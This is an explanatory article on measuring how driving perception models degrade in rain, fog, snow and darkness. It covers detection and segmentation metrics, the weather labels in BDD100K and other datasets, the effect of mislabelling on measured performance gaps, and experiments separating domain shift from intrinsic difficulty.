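# Testing driving perception models across weather, time of day and scene

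## What perception models do and how a loss of performance is measured

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns raw sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, including which road users are nearby, where they are, and where the road surface runs. Other software then plans a path and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Most perception models are neural networks, which learn a task from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Mahin, Das and colleagues note in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets that supply these examples. Some datasets exclude bad weather by design. For example, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded streets in 50 cities, most of them German, for *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*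 (2016), but chose not to film in heavy rain or snow because they thought such conditions needed specialised techniques and datasets.

A model that works well on a July afternoon may therefore do worse on a wet November night. The size of the measured drop depends on which score the tester picks, what data the comparison uses, and whether the tester subtracts one score from the other or divides them.

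### The tasks and the sensors

Most weather tests concern object detection or semantic segmentation. In object detection, the model determines whether an image contains objects of certain classes, such as cars or pedestrians, and puts a rectangular "bounding box" around each one (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, 2021). In semantic segmentation, the model gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, person or sky. Segmentation suits things that don't fit a rectangle, especially the road surface, but the labelled examples take far longer to make. Cordts and colleagues needed over an hour and a half per image for their finely labelled set. Other perception tasks include finding lane markings and following one object from frame to frame. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defined ten tasks on a single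 collection of driving videos.

Perception is not always a separate stage. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design, in which the system learns every step from sensor data to driving decisions. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perceptual component inside the model that still outputs objects and their attributes. A tester can check each object against the truth, but if a network outputs only steering and speed, the tester can judge little except the driving.

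Three kinds of sensor feed these models. A camera records light, so it is the sensor that can read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one. It is also the cheapest of the three, and Zhang and colleagues consider it one of the most vulnerable to weather. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Because it supplies its own light, it works at night. Radar does something similar with radio waves, measuring distance and speed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that radar can get through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera. But radar gives only coarse geometry, according to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving models in bad weather. Waymo's cars carry all three sensors. Tesla's driving software uses only video cameras, Fortune (2025) reported, so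 it has no lidar or radar to fall back on when the image degrades.

Bad weather degrades the image in several ways. Fog covers the scene in a nearly even grey that thickens with distance, so far objects lose contrast first. Rain streaks the view, but a single drop on the lens can do more harm than all the drops in the air because it blocks or distorts part of the picture. Heavy snowfall obscures the edges of objects. Flakes also melt on the lens and may refreeze into an opaque patch, and lying snow hides lane markings. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) treats snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a complete whiteout, with roads that may be snow-covered, slushy or icy.

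A wet road reflects headlights and street lamps, shows upside-down images of vehicles below the real ones, and can wash out painted lines. In the dark, the camera collects little light, so the image is noisy, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Headlights also put glare right beside deep shadow. Waymo (2026) gives this combination as a reason for building cameras with a wide dynamic range, which can record very bright and very dark areas at once.

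### Scoring a detector

For each object it reports, a detector puts out a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The tester compares these with boxes that human labellers drew, known as the ground truth. The measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that they cover together

An IoU of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no contact. The tester sets a threshold, often 0.5. A true positive (TP) is a detection of the right class whose IoU with a real object reaches the threshold, provided that no other detection has already claimed that object. Every other detection is a false positive (FP). A false negative (FN) is a real object that no detection matched. These rules penalise missed objects, duplicate boxes and false alarms alike, which is the stated aim of the scoring in the *ImageNet Large Scale Visual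 Recognition Challenge* (2014), a well-known image recognition contest. True negatives play no part. An image contains endless places where there is no pedestrian, and a detector earns nothing for leaving them alone, a point that *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) makes in its review of the metrics. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is therefore useless here, and testers use these instead:

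- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of detections that are correct
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds
- miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

Suppose an image shows four pedestrians, A to D, and each true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000. The detector's most confident box has the right size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right of A. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the union is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the IoU is 0.60. That passes. The detector puts out four more boxes, and the tester goes through all five in order of confidence:

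| Confidence | Where the box lies | IoU | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 pixels right of A | 0.60 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 12 pixels left of A | 0.54 | false positive (A already taken) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 5 pixels right of B | 0.78 | true positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 20 pixels right of C | 0.33 | false positive (poor fit) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
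| 0.30 | on a lamp post | 0 | false positive | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

No box is near D. There are therefore two true positives, three false positives and two false negatives (C and D), which gives a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.50 and a miss rate of 0.50. C counts as two errors, a false positive for the badly placed box and a false negative for the missed person, although a driver might well say that the system had noticed C. If the IoU threshold is raised to 0.75, only the box on B counts as a true positive, and precision falls to 0.20 and recall to 0.25.

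Precision and recall also move with the confidence below which the tester discards boxes. If the cut-off were 0.65, the last two rows would vanish and precision would rise to 0.67 at no cost in recall. Average precision (AP) removes this choice by summarising the whole curve of precision against recall. At each level of recall the tester takes the best precision available at that level or any higher one, and then measures the area under the resulting steps. In the example, recall climbs from 0 to 0.25 at a precision of 1.00 and from 0.25 to 0.50 at 0.67, and never gets further:

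AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.67 ≈ 0.42

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes. Two versions are common, and they give very different numbers. The first, often written mAP50, uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. The second comes from COCO, a large general-purpose image dataset, and averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Vision Meets Drones* (2018) describes the same averaging for its own contest. The COCO version rewards tight boxes, and a detector nearly always scores lower on it, so a mAP50 from one paper is not comparable with a COCO-style score from another.

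### Scoring pixels and confidence

Segmentation metrics count pixels instead of objects. Cordts and colleagues compute IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN) for each class over the whole test set, and average over the classes to get the mIoU. If 1,000 pixels belong to pedestrians and a model marks 900 pixels as pedestrian, 800 of them correctly, the IoU for that class is 800 ÷ (800 + 100 + 200) = 0.73.

Cordts and colleagues warn that this score favours objects that fill a large part of the image. For example, an image might contain one nearby pedestrian of 10,000 pixels and ten distant ones of 100 pixels each. A model that labels the near one perfectly and misses the other ten still scores 10,000 ÷ 11,000 = 0.91. To correct for this, Cordts and colleagues add a second version of the score that gives the pixels of small objects more weight. Their labellers also marked unclear regions as "void", and the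 score ignores void pixels. Labellers would presumably find more of the image unclear in fog or darkness, so ignoring void pixels could remove the hardest parts of the test.

None of these scores shows whether a model's confidence deserves trust. Expected calibration error (ECE) does. The tester sorts the detections into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its detections that are correct. Mahin and colleagues use this form:

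ECE = Σ (n_m ÷ N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of detections in bin m, N is the number in all bins, acc_m is the share of detections in bin m that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. For example, suppose 100 detections fall into two bins. The first has 60 detections with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 45 are correct, a share of 0.75. The second has 40 detections with an average confidence of 0.50, and half are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. ECE covers only the boxes that the detector outputs, so a missed pedestrian does not change it, and a well-calibrated detector can still miss many pedestrians.

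### How test data can differ from training data

The source is the data a model trains on, and the target is the different data it is tested on. For example, a model might train on sunny streets in California (source) and be tested on Swedish roads in winter (target). Any difference between the two distributions is a domain shift. In this case, the shift includes snow, different road signs, different cars and very likely a different camera.

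*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, models the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution P_d. Training and test data both follow the mixture Σ q_d P_d, but with different weights q_d. The kinds of shift differ in how the weights change between training and test.

In a subpopulation shift, every test condition also occurs in training, but in different proportions. Suppose 95 per cent of the pedestrians in a training set appear by day and 5 per cent at night, and a detector has a recall of 0.80 by day and 0.60 at night. Its overall recall is 0.79 on data with the training mix and 0.70 on a test set where half the pedestrians appear at night, although the detector has not changed. Koh and colleagues therefore typically judge models under subpopulation shift by their score on the worst domain, which in this example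 is 0.60 under either mix.

Domain generalisation is the attempt to make a model work in conditions that are absent from its training data. Mahin and colleagues, for example, train on clear daytime scenes and test, without any adjustment, on fog, rain, snow and night. In domain adaptation, developers may use data from the test conditions beforehand. They might continue training a clear-day detector on thousands of unlabelled foggy images, for instance. The boundaries are not always clear because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a test domain may occur in training but only very rarely. A driving dataset with a handful of foggy images among many thousands would be such a case.

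Some of the loss may not come from shift. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard to detect even for a model trained on plenty of night images. The loss that remains after training on the hard condition is that condition's intrinsic difficulty, and more training data of the same kind may do little to reduce it.

### Drop and retained share

With a score for clear conditions and one for adverse conditions in hand, there are two usual ways to express the loss:

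- drop = clear score − adverse score
- retained share = adverse score ÷ clear score

They can disagree about which model is the more robust. Here are two invented detectors:

| Detector | Clear mAP | Night mAP | Drop | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 71% |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 63% |

Y loses fewer points, but X keeps a larger share of its score. Measuring the drop in points tends to make a weak detector look better than it is, because it has few points to lose. Neither measure shows that X scores twice as high as Y at night, which is what a passenger would want to know.

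*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) reports three numbers for each detector: its score on clean images, its average score over 15 kinds of artificial image damage at five strengths each, and the ratio of the two. It ranks detectors by the average score on damaged images. The other two numbers let a reader distinguish a detector that is better on all images from one that loses less when images are damaged. Reporting all three seems right for weather tests too.

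The term "drop" has no settled definition. Mahin and colleagues use "Drop (%)" for the loss as a percentage of the clear score, which is 100 per cent minus the retained share. They set it to zero when a model does better in bad weather than in good. By that definition, X has a drop of 29 per cent and Y has a drop of 38 per cent, which reverses their order in the table's "drop" column.

Ratios can also hide a large increase in missed detections. If recall falls from 0.98 to 0.96, the model retains about 98 per cent of its recall, but its miss rate doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, and the miss rate is the relevant measure for pedestrian safety.

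### Where the two scores come from

Researchers can split a dataset by its labels for weather, time of day or type of scene and score each slice separately. They can train a model on clear images and test it on recordings from real fog, rain, snow or darkness. They can also add synthetic weather to clear images, or render a whole drive in a simulator, so that the scene stays the same while the conditions change. In a test facility, they can point sensors at a moving car in rain and fog of a chosen strength, as Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues did with radar, lidar and camera in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023). An audit compares miss rates between groups of pedestrians, such as adults and children, under the same condition. Investigators can also follow vehicles in everyday use and count crashes or failures, but they seldom learn which objects the detector missed.

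## How datasets record weather, time of day and scene, and how far the labels can be trusted

To compare a detector's recall in rain with its recall in clear weather, a tester has to know which images show rain. Testers normally get this from an environment label, a tag for the weather, time of day or type of scene in an image or recording. Images that share a label form a slice. A wrong label puts an image in the wrong slice, which changes the measured loss of recall even if every bounding box is correct.

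### The labels in BDD100K

Yu and colleagues built BDD100K from dashcam videos uploaded by tens of thousands of drivers in the United States. It contains 100,000 videos, each 40 seconds long, from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other regions. For the image tasks, labellers annotated the frame at the tenth second of each video. They gave it one value each for weather, scene (such as city street, highway or residential) and time of day, any of which can be "undefined".

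None of the labels has a severity level, so drizzle and a cloudburst are both "rainy". Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, counted the labels. These are their figures for the 69,863 labelled training images:

| Weather | Daytime | Dawn or dusk | Night | Time undefined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 2,004 | 22,884 | 2 | 37,344 |
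| Partly cloudy | 4,262 | 570 | 49 | 0 | 4,881 |
| Overcast | 7,551 | 1,147 | 72 | 0 | 8,770 |
| Rainy | 2,522 | 328 | 2,208 | 12 | 5,070 |
| Snowy | 2,862 | 436 | 2,249 | 2 | 5,549 |
| Foggy | 48 | 15 | 67 | 0 | 130 |
| Undefined | 7,029 | 527 | 442 | 121 | 8,119 |

Most researchers test on BDD100K's 10,000 validation images because the test labels are not public, but only 13 of those images are foggy. Michaelis and colleagues therefore left fog out of their test. They also dropped the partly cloudy, overcast and undefined images to separate the weather conditions more clearly, and cut the clear, rainy and snowy sets to 725 images each because average precision tends to fall as a test set grows.

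The night cells for "partly cloudy" and "overcast" are also nearly empty, with only 121 images between them, even though clouds are common at night. Labellers presumably chose "clear" whenever the sky was black and they saw no rain or snow. As a result, 82 per cent of night images are labelled "clear", against 34 per cent of daytime images, and the label means something different at night than it does by day.

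Comparing clear with rainy images without accounting for time of day can understate the effect of rain, because about 61 per cent of the clear images were taken at night but only 44 per cent of the rainy ones. Suppose a detector's recall in clear weather is 0.80 by day and 0.60 at night, and rain lowers both by 5 percentage points. If dawn and dusk count as day and the number of pedestrians per image is the same throughout, recall is about 0.68 on the clear images and 0.66 on the rainy ones, a gap of about 2 points instead of 5.

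The mix of scenes also varies with time of day. In the training set, 43 per cent of city-street images were taken at night, but only 22 per cent of residential ones. In the part of the data that Becker and colleagues used for training, city images contain an average of 2.9 people by day and 1.0 at night, and highway images at night contain about one person for every eleven images. When the images were shrunk to a width of 640 pixels, 82 per cent of vehicles on daytime highways were less than 32 pixels high, compared with 70 per cent on daytime city streets. Snow hardly ever settles around San Francisco Bay, so the snowy images must come largely from New York and other cold places.

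Undefined labels are spread unevenly. Most images with undefined weather are daytime images. Of the 129 tunnel images, 76 have no time of day, which is reasonable because a tunnel looks much the same at noon and midnight. The images are also not all independent. Becker and colleagues noticed that groups of up to 48 images share the first part of their file names, and treated each group as one unit in their statistics.

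### What one weather value leaves out

A single weather label cannot record both an overcast sky and rain, or both rain and fog. It also does not describe the road surface. Many BDD100K images tagged rainy or snowy show no wet or snowy road, and a road can stay wet long after the rain has stopped. The wet road may be a bigger problem for a camera than the rain itself, because of its reflections.

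That gap led to a re-annotation, RWVC-BDD, which covers about 13,300 of the images. Its labellers kept the original weather tag (clear, rainy or snowy) and added tags for road state and visibility. Road state is dry, wet or snowy, and a road with both water and snow counts as snowy. Visibility is poor if drops, flakes or dirt on the windscreen spoil the view, or if the wipers are visible, since a driver using the wipers probably needs them.

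*Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* (Heidecker, 2023), from the universities of Kassel and Passau, provides 11 attributes for about 80,000 images. It has separate fields for sky, precipitation, illumination, reflections and whether the windscreen is clear. A tester can therefore at least ask whether a drop in performance on "rainy" images comes from falling rain, a grey sky or a wet windscreen. BDD100K's pixel labels also have faults, which *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) attributes to the labelling tool, but these don't affect the weather tags.

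### How other datasets record conditions

Some datasets apply one label to a whole recording. *METEOR* (2021), which has 1,250 one-minute clips of Indian traffic, records general information such as road type once per clip and bounding boxes frame by frame. *TartanDrive 2.0* (2024), an off-road dataset from Pennsylvania, has one note per run for weather (dry, damp or snow) and one for lighting. Such labels take little work to produce, but if rain starts halfway through a drive, the weather label is wrong for half of the frames.

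*Boreas* (2022) also tags whole drives, but most of them follow the same route near the University of Toronto, repeated over a year. Comparing its snowy and sunny drives therefore keeps the location nearly constant, which isn't possible with BDD100K. The big general-purpose datasets nuScenes and Argoverse include bad weather but label it coarsely and without any measure of intensity, according to *Real-Time Environment Condition Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Introvigne, Ramazzina and colleagues, 2024).

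Some datasets use more detailed labels, though these still depend on a person's visual judgment. The *Mcity Data Collection for Automated Vehicles Study* (2019) has separate fields for weather, road condition and image quality, and the image quality values include blur and condensation on the lens. *Robusto-2* (2026), which tests models on clips from Lima and New York, distinguishes rain from heavy rain and a wet road from a flooded one.

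Labels can also come from instruments. For *RoadSaW*, a road-weather sensor on the vehicle measured how wet the surface was while cameras filmed it. Introvigne and colleagues used lidar to grade precipitation in DENSE, a large set of recordings from northern Europe. Raindrops and snowflakes show up in the lidar point cloud as isolated points. If more than 8 per cent of the points had fewer than three neighbours within a radius that grew with distance, they labelled the rain or snow as heavy, and otherwise as light. They took the threshold from tests in a weather chamber with rain of known strength, and also used it for snow after checking by eye that it seemed suitable.

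Weather services provide labels with the least effort. The Image2Weather dataset has over 180,000 photographs, labelled by matching the time and place of each one with data from a weather website. Introvigne and colleagues consider this insufficient because the weather can change too often. Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, add that weather services miss conditions that affect camera images, such as a local fog bank or snow still on the road after the snowfall has ended.

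### Hard images, weak models or noisy labels

Yu and colleagues trained a network to predict BDD100K's environment labels from the images, and its average accuracy for weather and scene was only around 50 to 60 per cent. How poor this is depends on how the average was calculated. If it is the share of all images predicted correctly, the network did about as well on weather as always answering "clear", which would be right for 53 per cent of the training images. If it is the mean of the accuracies for the six weather values, always answering "clear" would score only 17 per cent, so the network learned a good deal.

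Either way, the network and the labels often disagree, and part of the disagreement must come from the images. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) first used a general-purpose vision network to compare clear, rainy and snowy BDD100K images. The network's outputs were too similar across the three conditions because the scenes contained the same objects, so the researchers had to switch to a model trained specifically for weather. Rain seems to be the hardest of the three to recognise. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a model that takes both images and text recognised every snowy scene and over 90 per cent of clear ones, but classed some rainy scenes as clear when the visual signs of rain were faint.

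Introvigne and colleagues varied both the labels and the network on DENSE. Their network reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent with the original labels and 90 per cent after they relabelled the images using the same categories. Accuracy rose to 92 per cent with a richer set of categories, which allows fog and rain together and separates the road from the roadside. An older network, ResNet-50, reached only 83 per cent with those final labels. On this dataset, better labels and a better network each raised accuracy by about 10 points. The relabelling changed the test labels as well as the training labels, and lidar helped to produce some of the new ones, so part of the gain may reflect labels that are more consistent without being more correct.

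BDD100K probably suffers from all three problems, and noisy labels seem likely to be a substantial one, given how loosely "clear" applies at night. Time of day is surely its most reliable label. In the DENSE experiment, the final network was 99 per cent accurate on time of day but only 84 per cent accurate on road condition, where wet, partly snowy and fully snowy surfaces can look very similar.

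### Can a model do the labelling?

Testers could relabel any dataset and ignore its old tags if a network could recognise weather reliably. Results from 2026 are excellent as long as the test images resemble the training images. Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) collected 503,875 images for *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, had three people annotate each, and kept the majority label. Their 12 attributes include intensity, ground condition, glare, road spray and water on the windscreen. The best models score about 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when tested on images from the same collection.

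That test is easy, however, because the images come from only 227 videos, and every video contributes to both the training set and the test set. Training images from the same video are on average 63 frames apart, so the training set will usually contain a nearly identical image taken within a second or two of each test image. On Image2Weather, which was not used in training, F1 for weather type fell to between 0.76 and 0.82. Errors in Image2Weather's own labels, which come from a weather website, may explain some of that drop. On two other outside datasets, F1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.98.

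Maghsoumi and colleagues trained four networks on weather photographs, most of them not taken from a street viewpoint, and tested them on 1,886 street images. Accuracy, averaged over clear, rain, snow, fog and sand, was 94 to 95 per cent on images like the training photographs and 58 to 74 per cent on the street images. Domain adaptation with unlabelled street images raised accuracy on street images to between 79 and 85 per cent. These adapted figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used accuracy on the street images to decide when to stop training. The adapted networks recognised fog almost perfectly but clear weather only 50 to 64 per cent of the time, and two of the four did worse on clear images than before adaptation. This is a serious weakness for labelling a driving dataset, because most of the images show clear weather and the mislabelled ones would make up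 a large share of the bad-weather slices.

General-purpose models that handle images and text can't yet label weather reliably. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 800 frames from Seeing Through Fog, another name for the DENSE recordings. The models had to name the weather, and "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised dense fog in 96 per cent of daytime frames and 65 per cent of night frames, but light fog in only 56 per cent by day and 9 per cent at night. The other two models did no better at night.

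The same model classified 53 of the 200 frames that the dataset labels as clear as snowy, and in 47 of those 53 it also classified the road as snow-covered. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the model's "snow" category included snow on the ground, while the labellers used the word only for falling snow. A more accurate model would not resolve this kind of disagreement without a written definition of the label.

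### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

The effect of labelling errors on a comparison can be worked out. Let C be a detector's true recall in clear weather and R its true recall in rain. Among the pedestrians in images labelled "rainy", a share a are truly in rain. Among those in images labelled "clear", a share b are truly in rain. If labelling errors have nothing to do with how well the detector performs, each slice is a simple mixture:

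- measured recall on "rainy" images = aR + (1 − a)C
- measured recall on "clear" images = bR + (1 − b)C

Subtracting the first from the second gives

measured gap = (a − b) × (C − R)

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, the factor is 0.75, and a true gap of 20 points appears as 15. For example, if C is 0.80 and R is 0.60, recall is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64 on the "rainy" slice and 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.79 on the "clear" slice. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the same identity to measure whether an algorithm treats two groups of people equally when some of the group labels are wrong. They write the factor as 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of wrongly labelled cases in the two groups.

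The formula can also be used to estimate the true gap from the measured one. A tester could carefully relabel a random sample from each slice, estimate a and b, and divide the measured gap by a − b. The division enlarges the statistical uncertainty by the same factor. The result is exact only for scores that are averages over objects, such as recall and miss rate. For mAP, which depends on how all the detections in a slice rank against each other, the formula is only a rough guide.

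Labelling errors distort results most when a condition is rare. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives an example in which one worker in five is exposed to a hazard that raises the risk of lung cancer by 50 per cent, and the records classify 80 per cent of both exposed and unexposed workers correctly. The increase then appears as only about 20 per cent, because half of the workers recorded as exposed were not. In BDD100K, only about 7 per cent of training images show rain. If a labeller classified 80 per cent of both rainy and other images correctly, only 23 per cent of the images labelled "rainy" would show rain, as would 2 per cent of the rest. A 20-point performance gap between rainy and other images would then appear as about 4 points. Human labellers are presumably much better than that at spotting rain, but some of the adapted networks, which have trouble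 with clear images, might not be.

All this assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to detector performance, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Models miss faint rain and light fog, and hurried people may well miss them too. Suppose recall is 0.80 in clear weather, 0.75 in light rain and 0.55 in heavy rain, with equally many pedestrians in light and heavy rain. Average recall in rain is then 0.65, so the true gap is 15 points. If labellers tag only the heavy rain, and light rain makes up 5 per cent of the "clear" slice, the labelling errors widen the measured gap to 0.7975 − 0.55, or about 25 points. The formula, with a = 1 and b = 0.05, would have given about 14.

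Labels that depend on the state of the sensor raise a similar difficulty, because that state can also affect the detector. Drops on the windscreen may prompt a labeller to choose "rainy", and the same drops hide pedestrians from the detector. Grading rain by stray lidar points is fine for testing a camera, but for a lidar detector it sorts the frames partly by how poorly the lidar was working.

Even labelling errors that are unrelated to performance can exaggerate a gap when there are more than two categories, as *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* points out for levels of exposure in medical studies. Suppose recall is again 0.80 without rain, 0.75 in light rain and 0.55 in heavy rain, but labellers put some heavy rain in the "light" slice, where it makes up a fifth of the pedestrians. Recall on that slice falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.71, so light rain appears to lower recall by 9 points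 when the true drop is 5.

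## Experiments that split one dataset by its environment labels

With environment labels in hand, a tester can train a detector on one slice of a dataset and test it on another. Yu and colleagues did this twice with BDD100K. They divided the images by time of day, into daytime and non-daytime (night, dawn and dusk), and then by scene, into city streets and everything else. From each part they took 30,000 training images, and for comparison they took 30,000 at random from the whole dataset. On each set they trained a Faster R-CNN, a common type of detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. These are the COCO-style average precision scores, in per cent:

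| Training images | Score on daytime images | Score on non-daytime images |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random | 29.5 | 26.0 |

| Training images | Score on city images | Score on non-city images |
|---|---|---|
| City | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Non-city | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| Random | 28.7 | 26.6 |

The daytime detector loses 7.0 points on non-daytime images, and the city detector loses 3.0 points on non-city images. Yu and colleagues concluded that the gap between city and non-city is significant and that the gap between day and night is much bigger.

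The second row of each table complicates this. After training on 30,000 non-daytime images, the detector scored only 1.7 points higher on such images than the daytime detector did. It also scored slightly higher on daytime images, which it never saw in training, than on non-daytime ones. So most of the 7.0 points can't come from training on the wrong kind of image. The city detector even beat the non-city detector on non-city images, by 2.2 points.

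A likely reason is that Yu and colleagues gave the training sets the same number of images but not the same number of objects. City streets presumably contain more objects than highways, so 30,000 city images give a detector more examples to learn from. Daytime images probably have the same advantage over night images, since BDD100K's city images contain nearly three times as many people by day as by night. Yu and colleagues also report no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of a point or less may be due to chance.

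### A test in which darkness raised the score

Koh and colleagues considered BDD100K for WILDS, their collection of datasets with domain shifts, and got what looks like the opposite result. They had a model make nine yes/no predictions about each image instead of drawing boxes: whether it contains a bicycle, a bus, a car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian, a rider, a traffic light, a traffic sign or a truck. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over the nine object types.

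The time-of-day test used 64,993 training images, roughly half of them from daytime. The two test sets were 4,860 held-out images with the same mix and 4,742 non-daytime images from BDD100K's validation set. Over three training runs, accuracy averaged 87.1 per cent on the mixed images and 89.7 per cent on the non-daytime ones. The runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so variation between them does not explain the gain of 2.6 points. A second test used 53,277 training images from New York. Accuracy fell from 87.9 per cent on other New York images to 86.9 per cent on images from California.

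WILDS includes only datasets in which the shift causes a large drop in performance, so Koh and colleagues left BDD100K out and described it in an appendix. That rule makes sense for a collection meant to help people develop better training methods, but it also means that the drops in WILDS are not typical of domain shifts in general.

The time-of-day result is weak evidence of how a model copes with darkness absent from its training data. About half of the training images were non-daytime and all of the test images were, so this was a subpopulation shift. The move from New York to California did test domain generalisation, at least with regard to place.

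Koh and colleagues attribute the lack of a drop in accuracy to the task. They argue that drawing an accurate box around a car at night is hard, but noticing tail lights and concluding that a car is present is easier. They recommend using detection or segmentation in similar tests in future. Their argument explains well enough why accuracy did not fall, but it is less clear why the task would become easier in the dark.

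Another explanation, which they do not discuss, is that fewer non-daytime images may contain a pedestrian or a bicycle. The answer "absent" would then be right more often, and accuracy would go up without any improvement in the model. Suppose 40 per cent of the mixed images contain a pedestrian, but only 25 per cent of the non-daytime images do. On the mixed images, a model recognises the pedestrian in 70 per cent of the images that have one and correctly answers "absent" for 95 per cent of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.85. On the non-daytime images, it recognises the pedestrian in only 60 per cent of the images that have one and is still right for 95 per cent of the rest, but its accuracy rises to 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.86.

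These percentages are invented, but people really are rarer in BDD100K's night images, so the effect must account for some of the 2.6 points and could account for all of them. To find out, a tester would report the share of correct answers separately for images with and without the object, for each type of object and each slice. The mean of the two shares would work as a single score, because a model that always answers "absent" gets 50 per cent however rare the object is.

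### Separating domain shift from intrinsic difficulty

The easiest way to measure a shift is to compare a model's score on the source with its score on the target. Koh and colleagues call the source score a train-to-train reference, and they used one for BDD100K. The difference between the two scores can have two causes, because the target differs from the training data and may also be harder in itself. Their example is a dataset for finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. If farmers in the target region plant more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart there, and even a model trained on that region's fields would score lower.

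The remedy is to keep the test images the same and change the training images. There are two ways to do so:

| Reference | Training data of the reference model | Its test data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Source | Source | Confuses shift with a harder target |
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | Needs as many labelled target images as source images |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target together | Target | One model must fit both, which may lower the reference |

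Write S(A→B) for the score of a model that trains on A and is tested on B. With "night" as shorthand for non-daytime, the loss that Yu and colleagues measured then splits into two parts:

S(day→day) − S(day→night) = [S(day→day) − S(night→night)] + [S(night→night) − S(day→night)]

7.0 = 5.3 + 1.7

The first bracket is the intrinsic difficulty of the non-daytime images, and the second is the loss due to the shift. With the randomly trained detector as the mixed-to-test reference, the two terms are 4.6 and 2.4. In both calculations, only about a quarter to a third of the loss comes from a lack of non-daytime training images. More images of the same kind might still help, but replacing day images with night images recovers very little of the loss.

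For city and non-city images, the test-to-test reference divides the 3.0 points into 5.2 points of difficulty and minus 2.2 points of shift. Taken literally, the negative shift would mean that the detector does better when trained on images from the other environment. The mixed-to-test reference gives 2.9 points of difficulty and 0.1 of shift, which is much more believable. Non-city images seem to be both harder and less useful for training.

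A test-to-test reference can also understate the effect of a shift when the target has few training images. In *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used BDD100K's dawn and dusk images as the target. Their standard detector reached a mAP50 of 42.8 on this target after training on daytime images and 43.0 after training on dawn and dusk images, so the shift seems to lower the score by 0.2 points. But BDD100K's training set has 36,728 daytime images and only 5,027 from dawn or dusk. When they trained on day, night, dawn and dusk images together, the score rose to 50.8, which suggests a drop of 8.0 points.

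That second figure is also confounded, because the combined training set was larger. Koh and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing source images with target images, which keeps the total about the same. The larger number of images is unlikely to fully explain the figure, though, since adding only night images to the daytime ones lowered the dawn and dusk score from 42.8 to 36.1.

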